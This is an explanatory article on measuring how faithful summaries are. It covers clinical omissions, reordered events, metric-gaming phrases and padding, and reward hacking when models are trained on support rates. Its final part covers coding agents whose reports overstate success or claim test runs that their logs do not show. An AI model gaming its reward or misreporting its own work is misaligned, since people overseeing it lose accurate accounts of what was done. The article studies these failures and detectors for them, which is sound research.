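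The average can also stay high when a summary omits an important fact. Leaving out that the cause is unknown lowers the pump summary's score by 0.2, the same as leaving out Ruiz's repair would. It would be safer to mark a few facts as essential and reject any summary that lacks one of them, whatever its average. This applies the strict rule to coverage, and it works best for documents that follow a standard form, since the same facts are essential each time.

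### How often do summaries leave out something important?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have counted omissions separately from false statements. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith and colleagues (2025) evaluated summaries of 100 emergency visits to a San Francisco hospital. Of GPT-4's summaries, 10% contained inaccurate information, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% omitted something clinically relevant. Only 33% had no errors of any kind.

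These figures can be used to estimate how many of the summaries would have passed a perfect faithfulness check despite an omission. Between 48 and 58 of the 100 summaries had no inaccuracies or hallucinations, depending on how far the first two groups overlap. Of those, 33 also had no omissions, so the other 15 to 25 left out something relevant. A support rate of 1 would have been misleading for roughly a third of the summaries that received it.

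Inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan for the patient's care, while omissions were mostly in the history of the complaint and the physical examination. A doctor who reread only the sentences flagged by a faithfulness checker would mostly be looking in the wrong section for omissions. Most errors were unlikely to do harm, and the average harm rating was 0.57 out of 7, but three errors had the potential for permanent harm or worse. GPT-4 is an old model, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

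A count of omissions doesn't distinguish a missing allergy from a missing normal blood pressure reading. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies errors and assesses the harm they could cause. It also includes a procedure for comparing successive versions of a summarisation system, so developers can see whether a change has made the summaries safer.

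A newer study found fewer omissions in a model's summaries than in clinicians' summaries. Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, compared the two for 401 newborns who had been in intensive care in India. Clinicians helped draw up a list of 72 items that a discharge summary should cover, such as the duration of antibiotic treatment. An item counted as omitted only if the patient's record contained the information and the summary didn't. The model's summaries scored 0.91 for completeness and the clinicians' 0.67, the largest difference among the five qualities measured.

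Singh and colleagues also revised the model's prompts 15 times, using omissions as feedback. Omissions per patient fell from 2.48 to 1.81 in the later version. Measuring coverage is useful in practice because a list of missing items shows which part of the prompt to change.

The comparison with clinicians is less convincing. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini both wrote the summaries and graded them, so it could have missed the same facts both times. The developers had also refined the prompts to reduce omissions, while the clinicians wrote theirs as part of their ordinary work. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how closely each text followed the list. Clinicians could also have left out an item because it didn't matter for that baby.

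The system itself could cause omissions in long records. For most sections, the model received only the last 8,000 characters of the source text, so the earliest notes were dropped. If the model found nothing for a section, and a second search of related notes also failed, the system wrote "Not documented during admission" in the summary. That statement would be false if the information was in the dropped text. The omission would then produce a checkable claim, but only a judge with the full record could reject it.

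Epic IP Insights, which summarises patient records in a group of seven hospitals, used an even smaller part of the record. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, in which the tool's 706 summaries drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Clinical notes repeat a great deal, so a small selection could contain most of what matters, and Yesil Science's description of the tool as ignoring more than 94% of the record isn't an omission rate. But a fact that occurs only in the unused notes can't be in the summary, and a checker that received only the notes the tool had used wouldn't detect the omission.

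The researchers also compared 385 pairs of summaries, each consisting of an original and a version the tool regenerated. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two different summaries of a patient can both be fully supported if each leaves out something the other includes. A doctor who sees only one cannot know what the other contained.

Omissions can be just as serious when the source is very short. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, had AI systems summarise videos of a car hitting a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), there were two nearly identical animated clips. In the one it describes, which lasts 25 seconds, the car turns and hits the pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. Two consumer AI systems produced 20 summaries, 19 of which didn't mention the collision. A summary that left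 it out could still get a perfect support rate by describing the red car, the junction and the pedestrian correctly.

This result doesn't show that models would leave the collision out of a summary of a written accident report. The systems had to recognise it in moving images first, and they may have failed to detect it. The study also covers only one kind of event. But a claim-by-claim check can't detect the omission whatever its cause, so the omission doesn't affect the score.

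Sim, Eiger and Kohno also tested how summaries affect memory. People watched the accident and then read an AI-generated summary that was either accurate or misleading. Those who read the misleading one were significantly less likely to remember the event correctly. The experiment tested misleading information rather than omissions alone, so it doesn't show that people forget whatever a summary leaves out. It does suggest that seeing an event doesn't reliably protect people against a bad summary of it.

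### True claims that mislead together

A summary can also mislead by the way it combines true claims. The new pump summary mentions the repair and the restart in the same sentence, which suggests that the repair solved the problem. The log records the same events in the same order, but it also includes the sentence warning against this conclusion. The summary never states that the seal caused the stoppage, so a splitter cannot extract that claim.

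Changing the order of events can have a similar effect. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a couple, Amy and Mike. Mike was violent, they broke up, and Amy later went out with John. A rearranged version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked Mike's violence.

Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 human-written summaries of television episodes and books, each with four rearranged versions. A language model made these in three steps:

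1. It split the summary into events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the events. In the easiest version to detect, 80% to 90% of all pairs of events are in the wrong order. In the hardest, only 5% to 15% are.
3. The model wrote a new text one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the ones before it.

Zheng and colleagues had two people check 200 of the rearranged texts. Nearly all the texts contained the same events as the original but had a different meaning. The next table shows how often each method would score a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen rearranged one. Guessing would give 50%.

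| Method | What it checks | Easiest version | Hardest version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic facts | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| SummaC, complex version | Sentences | 57% | 56% | 56% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 57% | 56% | 57% |
| gpt-4o-mini | Whole summary, one rating | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| DoveScore | Facts and order of events | 69% | 58% | 65% |

FActScore did no better than guessing. It used gpt-4o-mini to check the facts, but the same model reached 64% when it rated the whole summary. Splitting the text evidently removed information the model needed. Even 64% is poor, though the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be better at noticing a changed order.

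Whether the rearranged texts consist entirely of true statements, as Zheng and colleagues describe them, depends on how one splits them into claims. "Amy went out with John, and then Mike became violent" is false as a single claim and becomes two true claims only if the splitter drops "and then". If the splitter kept the order of events in the claims, as Magomere and colleagues' method tries to do for cause and attribution, an existing metric could catch some of these errors.

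DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose, checks the order separately. It divides the claims into events and descriptions and verifies each one against the source. It then puts the supported events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the summary, and counts the pairs whose order differs:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here E is the share of events that the source supports, D is the share of descriptions that it supports, and α is the share of claims that are events. O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

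Suppose a pump summary states that Ruiz replaced the seal, that the pump then stopped, that it was soon running again, and that the second inspection is set for 10 March. This order makes it look as if Ruiz caused the stoppage. If the splitter drops "then", the source supports all four claims, which are three events and one description. One of the three pairs of events is in the wrong order, so O is 2/3. The score is 3/4 × 1 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.75, compared with a support rate of 1.

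DoveScore scored at least eight points higher than the other methods that split the text. But it was only one point better than asking gpt-4o-mini for a single rating, and slightly worse on the hardest versions. Its main advantage over a rating is that it can show which events are in the wrong order. It would still give a perfect score to the summary at the start of this section, which keeps the events in order and misleads only by what it leaves out.

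### Half-truths

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Suppose the log also recorded that the pump stopped again at 17:30. The log would still support the claim that the pump restarted at 16:00, but a summary that ended there would leave readers thinking the pump was running.

Dey and Collomosse distinguish this problem from the one that Zhou and colleagues found in financial summaries, where the source supports each part of a claim but doesn't connect the parts.

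To measure how often this or a similar mistake lies behind a verdict, Dey and Collomosse use an entailment model to calculate the share of accepted claims that are fully entailed by the cited evidence. On one fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B judged 67.4% of the claims correctly, but the evidence it cited entailed only 29.7% of the claims it accepted. A correct verdict can therefore rest on evidence that doesn't establish the claim.

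The remedy compares the full claim with every group of three neighbouring sentences in the evidence. If no group strongly supports the claim, the program can reject it even after initially accepting it. In ten of twelve tests, this increased the share of accepted claims that had sufficient evidence. The method could wrongly reject a claim whose evidence is spread over a long document, although the program makes an exception when the evidence already collected is strong enough.

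The method doesn't handle half-truths. Dey and Collomosse put these in a separate category, for claims that one passage supports but that fail because of the surrounding context, a missing condition or an omitted opposing fact. Rereading the cited passage can't help if the fact that changes how the claim should be read is elsewhere. They leave the problem to separate research on verification that accounts for omissions.

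Which facts a summary includes may also influence what readers decide to do. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports an experiment in which people who read chatbots' summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. The researchers also measured changes in sentiment and a tendency to rely too much on the beginning of a text, either of which could make a summary one-sided without adding anything false. But the headline gives a hallucination rate of 60%, so false statements may account for part of the difference.

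An evaluator could look for half-truths by prompting a language model to list what a reader would conclude from the summary, then checking those conclusions against the source. For the new pump summary, the model might list that a faulty seal had stopped the pump and that the problem was over. A judge with the log would label both unsupported. The model might also list conclusions that few readers would draw, so people would have to check a sample of them before anyone used the results in a score.

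## Can a summary score higher without becoming more faithful?

Adding supported claims to a summary can raise its support rate without correcting any of its errors. The pump summary that blames a worn seal, gives the wrong inspection date and invents the pump's age has three supported claims out of six. With k more supported claims, its support rate becomes (3 + k) / (6 + k). Adding 24 raises the rate to 0.9, but the summary still gives readers the wrong inspection date.

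The table shows some cheaper changes.

| Change to the summary | Claims supported | Support rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Copy "14:10, pump stopped" and "16:00, pump restarted" from the log | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| Add that the pump has a seal, that it had been running and that somebody worked on it | 6 of 9 | 0.67 |
| Reword "Ruiz replaced the seal" three times | 6 of 9 | 0.67 |
| Keep only "the pump stopped on 3 March" | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |

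Copying, trivial claims and repetition don't raise the score under the strict rule, because the false claims remain. But the strict rule favours short summaries even more than the support rate does. Deleting only the three false claims would be a real improvement, but it would get the same score of 1 as deleting nearly everything.

### Edits and phrases that change the score

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether metrics respond to factual errors or to superficial features of the text. They compared QuestEval, the complex version of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini, which they prompted to rate each summary's consistency with its source.

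One test of the metrics used a small neural network trained to predict human factuality labels from surface features alone, such as how many word pairs and names the summary shares with the source, how many of its words are new, and how much shorter it is. A summary counted as easy if the network predicted its label correctly and confidently, hard if the network was confidently wrong, and medium otherwise. Every metric did worse on the hard summaries than on the easy ones. QuestEval and SummaC dropped sharply, while UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini dropped less.

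Ramprasad and Wallace take this as a sign that the metrics may rely on superficial cues. That is plausible, but part of the drop could come from wrong human labels. If the network predicts the right verdict and the annotator gave the wrong one, the summary is put in the hard group, and a good metric loses points on it too.

The next experiment used unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. A language model also rewrote the summaries in ways that should not affect their faithfulness, such as by paraphrasing them, reordering sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good metric's score should rise after the correction but stay about the same after the rewriting. GPT-4o-mini's scores mostly followed this pattern. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. For the other four metrics, adding a source sentence to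 a summary that was still wrong often raised the score at least as much as correcting it.

MiniCheck and UniEval also gave lower scores when a statement was reworded as an equivalent negative. For example, one summary said that the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day, and the reworded version said that the author did not realise the test was not on that day. Scores from a newer version of MiniCheck fell in the same way in the long-document test by Mujahid and colleagues.

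Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for text that raises scores without adding information. They took the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric and searched for word pairs unusually common in them. These included "the document" and "document discusses", so they tried the fragment "the document discusses" as a whole summary. They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. Such phrases scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction did. This was often more than the gain from replacing a small summarisation model with a much larger one such as GPT-4.

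In one example, chosen for its effect, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to the claim that water has a "structural memory". Adding "The document discusses" after the claim raised the score to 0.49, which is the average of 0.005 and the 0.98 that the fragment scored alone. So MiniCheck still scored the bad claim low, but averaging hid this. Averaging also explains UniEval's example. AlignScore's and SummaC's scores rose by more than averaging explains, so the phrase probably also affected how they scored the claim itself.

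A pipeline that filters out uncheckable statements should discard these phrases before any checker scores them. Even without a filter, GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed in response to them. QuestEval's scores also held steady, but this is not very reassuring because they didn't respond to real corrections either.

### Sources that contradict what the judge knows

GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace paired true claims from Wikipedia with false variants. They also paired the original articles with versions altered to support the false claims. The judge should give the higher score to whichever claim is supported by the article it is shown, even if that claim is false.

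GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original articles and in about 3% with the altered ones. The average gap between the two scores also shrank. The effect is modest, since the judge still ranked about 97% of pairs correctly. But the 3% counts only reversals, so it can miss cases where the judge accepted an unsupported claim by giving both claims high scores.

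Later results on newer models are mixed. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models judge only whether answers to questions matched a given reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because judges rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the version that doesn't. Larger models were not consistently better, and more detailed instructions helped little.

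GPT-5.2 could still fail to follow a passage that contradicted its knowledge, despite the seemingly reassuring result from its predecessor, GPT-5. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer multiple-choice questions from a passage and ignore their own knowledge. Some passages contradicted that knowledge implausibly, for example by attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate on these than when the passage agreed with its knowledge.

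The difference may arise because answering a question from a strange passage is probably harder than comparing two short answers. Neither study tested summaries. The risk for ordinary documents seems small with recent judges, but anyone scoring summaries of fiction, rumours or recently changed facts should test the judge on altered sources first.

### Taking the padding out of the score

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* how far padding can raise a FActScore. They trained Mistral-7B to fill biographies either with trivial statements, such as that a footballer plays in a football league, or with easy facts repeated in different words. Its ordinary biographies scored 54%, the trivial ones 83% and the repetitive ones 78%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82% with trivial statements.

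Their remedy, Core, works between the splitting step and the verdicts. It selects claims under three conditions:

1. The sentence that a claim came from must entail it, with some allowance for errors.
2. No selected claim may entail another, which removes repetitions.
3. Among the sets that meet these conditions, Core picks the one with the highest total weight.

The weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only trivial facts about the subject, such as that a person exists and breathes:

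Weight of claim c = −log P(c | trivial facts)

A claim that the trivial facts make 95% likely gets a weight of 0.05, while one they make 1% likely gets 4.6. Core also drops claims that the trivial facts entail. In the pump summary, "Ruiz replaced the seal" entails that the pump has a seal and that somebody worked on it, and "the pump stopped on 3 March" entails that it had been running. Core would therefore remove all three trivial additions and the three rewordings, and both padded summaries would return to 0.5.

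With Core, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 50%, its trivial ones 36% and its repetitive ones 22%. GPT-2's trivial biographies fell below 1%. Jiang and colleagues also inserted errors into good biographies and then added padding. With enough padding, the versions with errors scored higher than the clean ones on FActScore, but never with Core.

Core depends on its entailment models, and somebody has to write or generate the list of trivial facts for each kind of text. Core also doesn't penalize copying or brevity. The two entries copied from the pump log are informative and don't repeat anything, so that summary would keep its 0.63. The one-claim summary would keep its perfect score.

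A coverage score penalizes short summaries that leave out key facts. "The pump stopped on 3 March" contains one of the log's five key facts, so its coverage is 0.2. Its support rate is 1, and the harmonic mean of the two scores is 0.33. The original summary, with a support rate of 0.5 and coverage of 0.6, gets 0.55. But a summary that copied the whole log would score 1 on both measures, so coverage needs a limit on length or copying.

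Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, give a simple formula for what copying is worth. Let a be the support rate of the sentences that a model writes itself, c the support rate of those it copies, and ρ the share of sentences that it copies:

Support rate = a + ρ(c − a)

In one set of model responses, human annotators found 12.2% of the models' own sentences unsupported, but only 1.9% of the copied ones. At those rates, a model that copies nothing would score 0.88 and one that copies half its sentences would score 0.93, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

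An evaluator can therefore report the support rate for the model's own sentences separately. Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also occur in the source. This test misses close paraphrases, and it would also miss the copied pump entries, which are only three words long. Copied sentences are usually supported, and some readers prefer exact quotations. Copying becomes a problem when people take the higher score as evidence that the model has become better at summarising in its own words.

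### What happens when a model is trained on the score

Training can lead a model to pad its summaries for a higher score without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. If the model can raise its score without writing more faithful summaries, it will tend to learn to do so, which researchers call reward hacking.

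Pham and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. The task is long-form question answering rather than summarisation, but the score is the same. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on one dataset, with the last column giving how often the expected short answers appeared in its responses.

| Training reward | Sentences supported | Words copied | Average length | Questions declined | Expected answers given |
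|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support rate | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Support rate, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Support rate, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The model trained on the support rate alone scored almost perfectly by copying more and writing very little. Each penalty blocked one shortcut but encouraged another. With the copying penalty, the model declined most questions, and two thirds of its sentences contained so little information that the question alone supported them, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

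The training method made this worse because it rewarded each answer as a whole. When an answer scored high, training made any copied or empty sentences in it more likely, along with the good ones.

Pham and colleagues propose a fix that gives credit to a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, the passages support it and the question alone doesn't. It also compares each sentence with all the sentences sampled for that question, so a good sentence can gain even if the rest of its answer is poor. Across four models and five datasets, this cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% at the median and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Human annotators who checked one model's answers found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. The main drawback is that the models decline fewer questions, including fewer of those that the passages can't answer.

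Ranking these models by the ordinary support rate would have put the worse group first. Averaged over all the tests, the models trained with the drift penalty scored 92.7% and those trained with the repaired reward scored 90.6%. But when a language model compared whole answers with those of the untrained model, the drift-penalty models won 43.6% of the time and the repaired-reward models won 51.0%, with ties counting as half.

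### Rewarding detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a different shortcut. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions and checked its claims against web pages with a faster version of VeriScore. When they asked an early version of the model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

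Their reward therefore has three parts. F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise:

Reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The first part measures precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two count. The table shows averages over six test sets. GPT-4o, which was not used in the training reward, judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's.

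| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that precision rewards make answers shorter, yet in this comparison the answers became more detailed even when precision was the only reward. The "+ 1" in the formula may be the reason. It is there to avoid dividing by zero, but because of it an answer consisting of one correct claim scores 0.5, while an answer consisting of 50 correct claims scores 0.98.

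Rewarding detail as well as precision gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance reward to the precision reward, without the detail reward, lowered precision by less than two points and raised the win rate by 11 points. No human readers checked the answers, so the win rates depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

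Other repairs favour shorter text instead. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factuality reward with a general quality reward and a penalty for long or redundant answers. Whether a reward should favour longer or shorter text depends on which shortcut the model has learned.

*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) has a model read a scientific paper in pieces and update a summary of at most 500 tokens after each piece. Another model then answers multiple-choice questions from the final summary alone. It gains a point for a right answer, loses a third of a point for a wrong one and can abstain.

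Answers to questions come too late to show which update lost an important detail, so Jeong and colleagues add two rewards at every step. The first measures how much the summary raises the probability of the correct answers. On its own, this could encourage the model to invent plausible details that happen to fit. The second therefore measures how much more likely the summary's words become given the previous summary and the new text. Those sources don't make an invented detail more likely, so it adds nothing to this reward.

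The table compares the papers' final summaries, with GPT-4.1 as the judge of support.

| Method | Claims supported | Supported claims per summary | Score on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 98.0% | 33.0 | 31.3% |
| Training without the grounding reward | 98.4% | 49.9 | 51.5% |
| Training without the question score | 98.1% | 63.4 | 50.3% |
| Full method | 97.5% | 54.0 | 66.4% |

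The full method has the lowest support rate of the four but is by far the most useful for answering the questions. The number of supported claims is also an unreliable guide, because the model trained without the question score kept the most claims but apparently often kept the wrong ones.

The grounding reward mattered more for accuracy when the same method used long conversations to summarise what users wanted, because the model had to infer much that the users hadn't stated. With the full method, 4.3% of the claims in the summaries contradicted the conversation, compared with 6.5% without the grounding reward and 11.0% with prompting only. The full method's summaries also contained about twice as many supported claims as those from either alternative.

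## Can an AI agent's report on its own work be checked against its log?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to read files, edit them or run commands. When it finishes, it usually writes a short report for the person who set the task. The software that runs the agent keeps a log of each tool call and its result. The report is therefore a summary whose source is the log, and a program can split the report into claims and look for each one in the log.

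Suppose an agent has to fix how a program displays a pump's inspection dates. According to its log, it opened a file, changed one line and committed the change (saved it to the project's history). Its report reads: "I fixed the date display, all tests pass, and the change is committed." The log contains the commit but no test run, so it doesn't support the claim that all tests pass. "Fixed" is harder to judge, because the log shows an edit but not whether the dates now display correctly.

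### Unfaithful claims in developers' sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They started from errors that users had noticed, drawing on an earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. For that study, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, including those in SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent had misreported its own work. Yang and colleagues took 1,221 of these annotated episodes and kept those in which the agent, once challenged, acknowledged that its claim was wrong or unsupported. They then compared the claims with the logs and sorted 339 of them into four categories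 and eleven subtypes. They couldn't classify another 56 because the records were not enough to establish what had happened.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", although the agent had sent its change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One audio component caused the silence, though no test had isolated it |
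| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The new version is "deployed and healthy", based on a check of the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. In 110 claims in the largest category, the agent reported work as complete when part of it was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour that failed under some condition, and in another 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked.

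One of these 56 concerned a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested whether it would initialise with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally and without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. The log contains a test that passed, so a judge that only looked for a successful test would accept the claim. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting instead that initialisation with a mock client had succeeded and that startup in OpenCode had not yet been checked.

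The shares in the table cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Users easily notice a plugin that hangs, but they may never discover a wrong explanation, so overstated success probably makes up a smaller share of all errors than of those in the table. To measure how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues labelled 435 reports from a separate random sample of sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and more than one in 100. Their published accuracy figures imply that about 21% of the claims they could settle were unfaithful, a support rate of about 79%.

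Most of these errors are probably not severe. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, such as declaring incomplete tasks done or concealing ongoing errors, in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

### How the detector works

Yang and colleagues' program, FaithDetector, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as its judge. The model receives the whole report and the log up to that point, but no later events, such as a complaint from the user. Its instructions, which follow the four categories, are to check what the agent observed, which file or version the evidence belongs to, how much of the work is complete and whether the evidence establishes each explanation. The model lists the checkable claims, compares each with the log and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts and a reason.

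For the baseline, the same model receives the same material and a single question, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The comparison covers 2,356 claims from the random sample.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims missed (false acceptances) | 13% | 40% |
| Faithful claims flagged (false alarms) | 2% | 4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.4% | 77.8% |
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 scores for the two labels) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

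The baseline wasn't required to judge every claim, and any claim it didn't mention counted as accepted. Part of FaithDetector's lead may therefore come from judging claims one by one rather than from the four categories. The same researchers designed the detector and labelled the reports, and they warn that the detector and the labels may share errors. For these reasons, the result is not comparable with the roughly 80% that the best judges reach on LLM-AggreFact.

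In one report, FaithDetector caught a claim of "infinite scroll" where the code had a "Load more" button. In another, it flagged the claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted that claim because the file hadn't existed before, the command succeeded, and it normally creates that file. This is another example of the outside knowledge problem, but here the judge was stricter than the annotators.

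### Putting plan, log and report into the same terms

Many agents also state a plan before they act. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, logs and final reports in SWE-chat, which contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the planned steps from the agents' prose and the claims from their reports. Fixed rules then assigned every step, claim and tool call to one of six types: reading, writing, executing, using the network, organising (such as updating a task list) and other. This turned each session that had a plan, a log and a report into three sequences of action types.

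Let LCS be the length of the longest series of types that occurs in the same order in two sequences, as in ROUGE-L. The two main measures are:

- Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan
- Repair = LCS(report, plan) / length of report − LCS(report, log) / length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read, write and execute, but its log contains only two reads and a write. In its report, the agent claims a write and an execution ("I fixed the display and ran the tests"). One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so divergence is 0.33. Both claimed actions are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive repair value means that the report matches the plan better than it matches the log.

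Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair was exactly 0, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the logs when agents followed their plans, and to move towards the plan when agents departed from it. Some of this correlation may come from the method, because the rules classify plans and reports by their wording but tool calls by the name of the tool or command. If the rules misclassify the same phrase in a plan and a report, both divergence and repair go up.

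The reports' claims also referred to an average of only 9.4% of the logged actions, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report four claims. Leaving actions out isn't a fault in itself, because few users want to hear about every file the agent opened, but it means a reader learns little about how the agent reached its result. A model given only the report scored an average F1 of 0.20 at reconstructing the types of action.

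Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and found support for 36 of the claims, while the judge had found support for 66. It had accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims, a false acceptance rate of 59%. They therefore draw no conclusion from the pipeline's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. The hand-checked claims are still useful as examples:

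| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Label by hand |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through test files, but no test run | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Reading and status checks, but no command that creates a pull request (a proposed change for others to review) | Unsupported |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posts a comment on it | Supported |

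### What a missing entry proves

Judges often accept claims that a document doesn't mention. Missing information is easier to interpret in a log, because agent software is supposed to record every tool call, whereas a document leaves out most of what happened. If a complete log has no command that creates a pull request, it contradicts the claim that the agent created one. If it has no test run, it contradicts "I ran the tests", but "all tests pass" is only unsupported, because the tests might pass if somebody ran them.

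*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used this property of logs to test 12 models on five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit. Without needing a judge, a program counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files.

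In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It claimed a complete review in 53% of its reports on those runs, didn't mention the unopened files in 27% and disclosed them in 20%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work. Reports that didn't mention the unopened files would pass a claim-by-claim check.

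Checking a report against a log is reliable only if the log is accurate. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by agent software and found 33 that would mislead a reader, mostly because one program, SWE-agent, had left out tool calls that took place. A checker would wrongly reject a true claim about one of those calls.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) counts a missing log entry as contradicting a claim only if the log that should contain it is complete for the period. Suppose a company claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the company. If the approval server's log is complete and shows no approval for one of these emails, the claim is contradicted. If the server has lost the log for the hour in question, nobody can tell whether the email was approved. Digital signatures can show that nobody altered the entries,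 but not that every action has an entry. Testing for completeness requires a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail server's list of delivered messages.

### The gap between an action and its outcome

Even a complete log may not show whether the agent achieved its goal. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result. Every command worked, but the agent had pushed to the wrong repository, so the task was not done. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives simpler examples, such as an agent that reports that the tests pass after the test program has crashed. A judge that checks the report only by looking for a test command in the log would miss that error.

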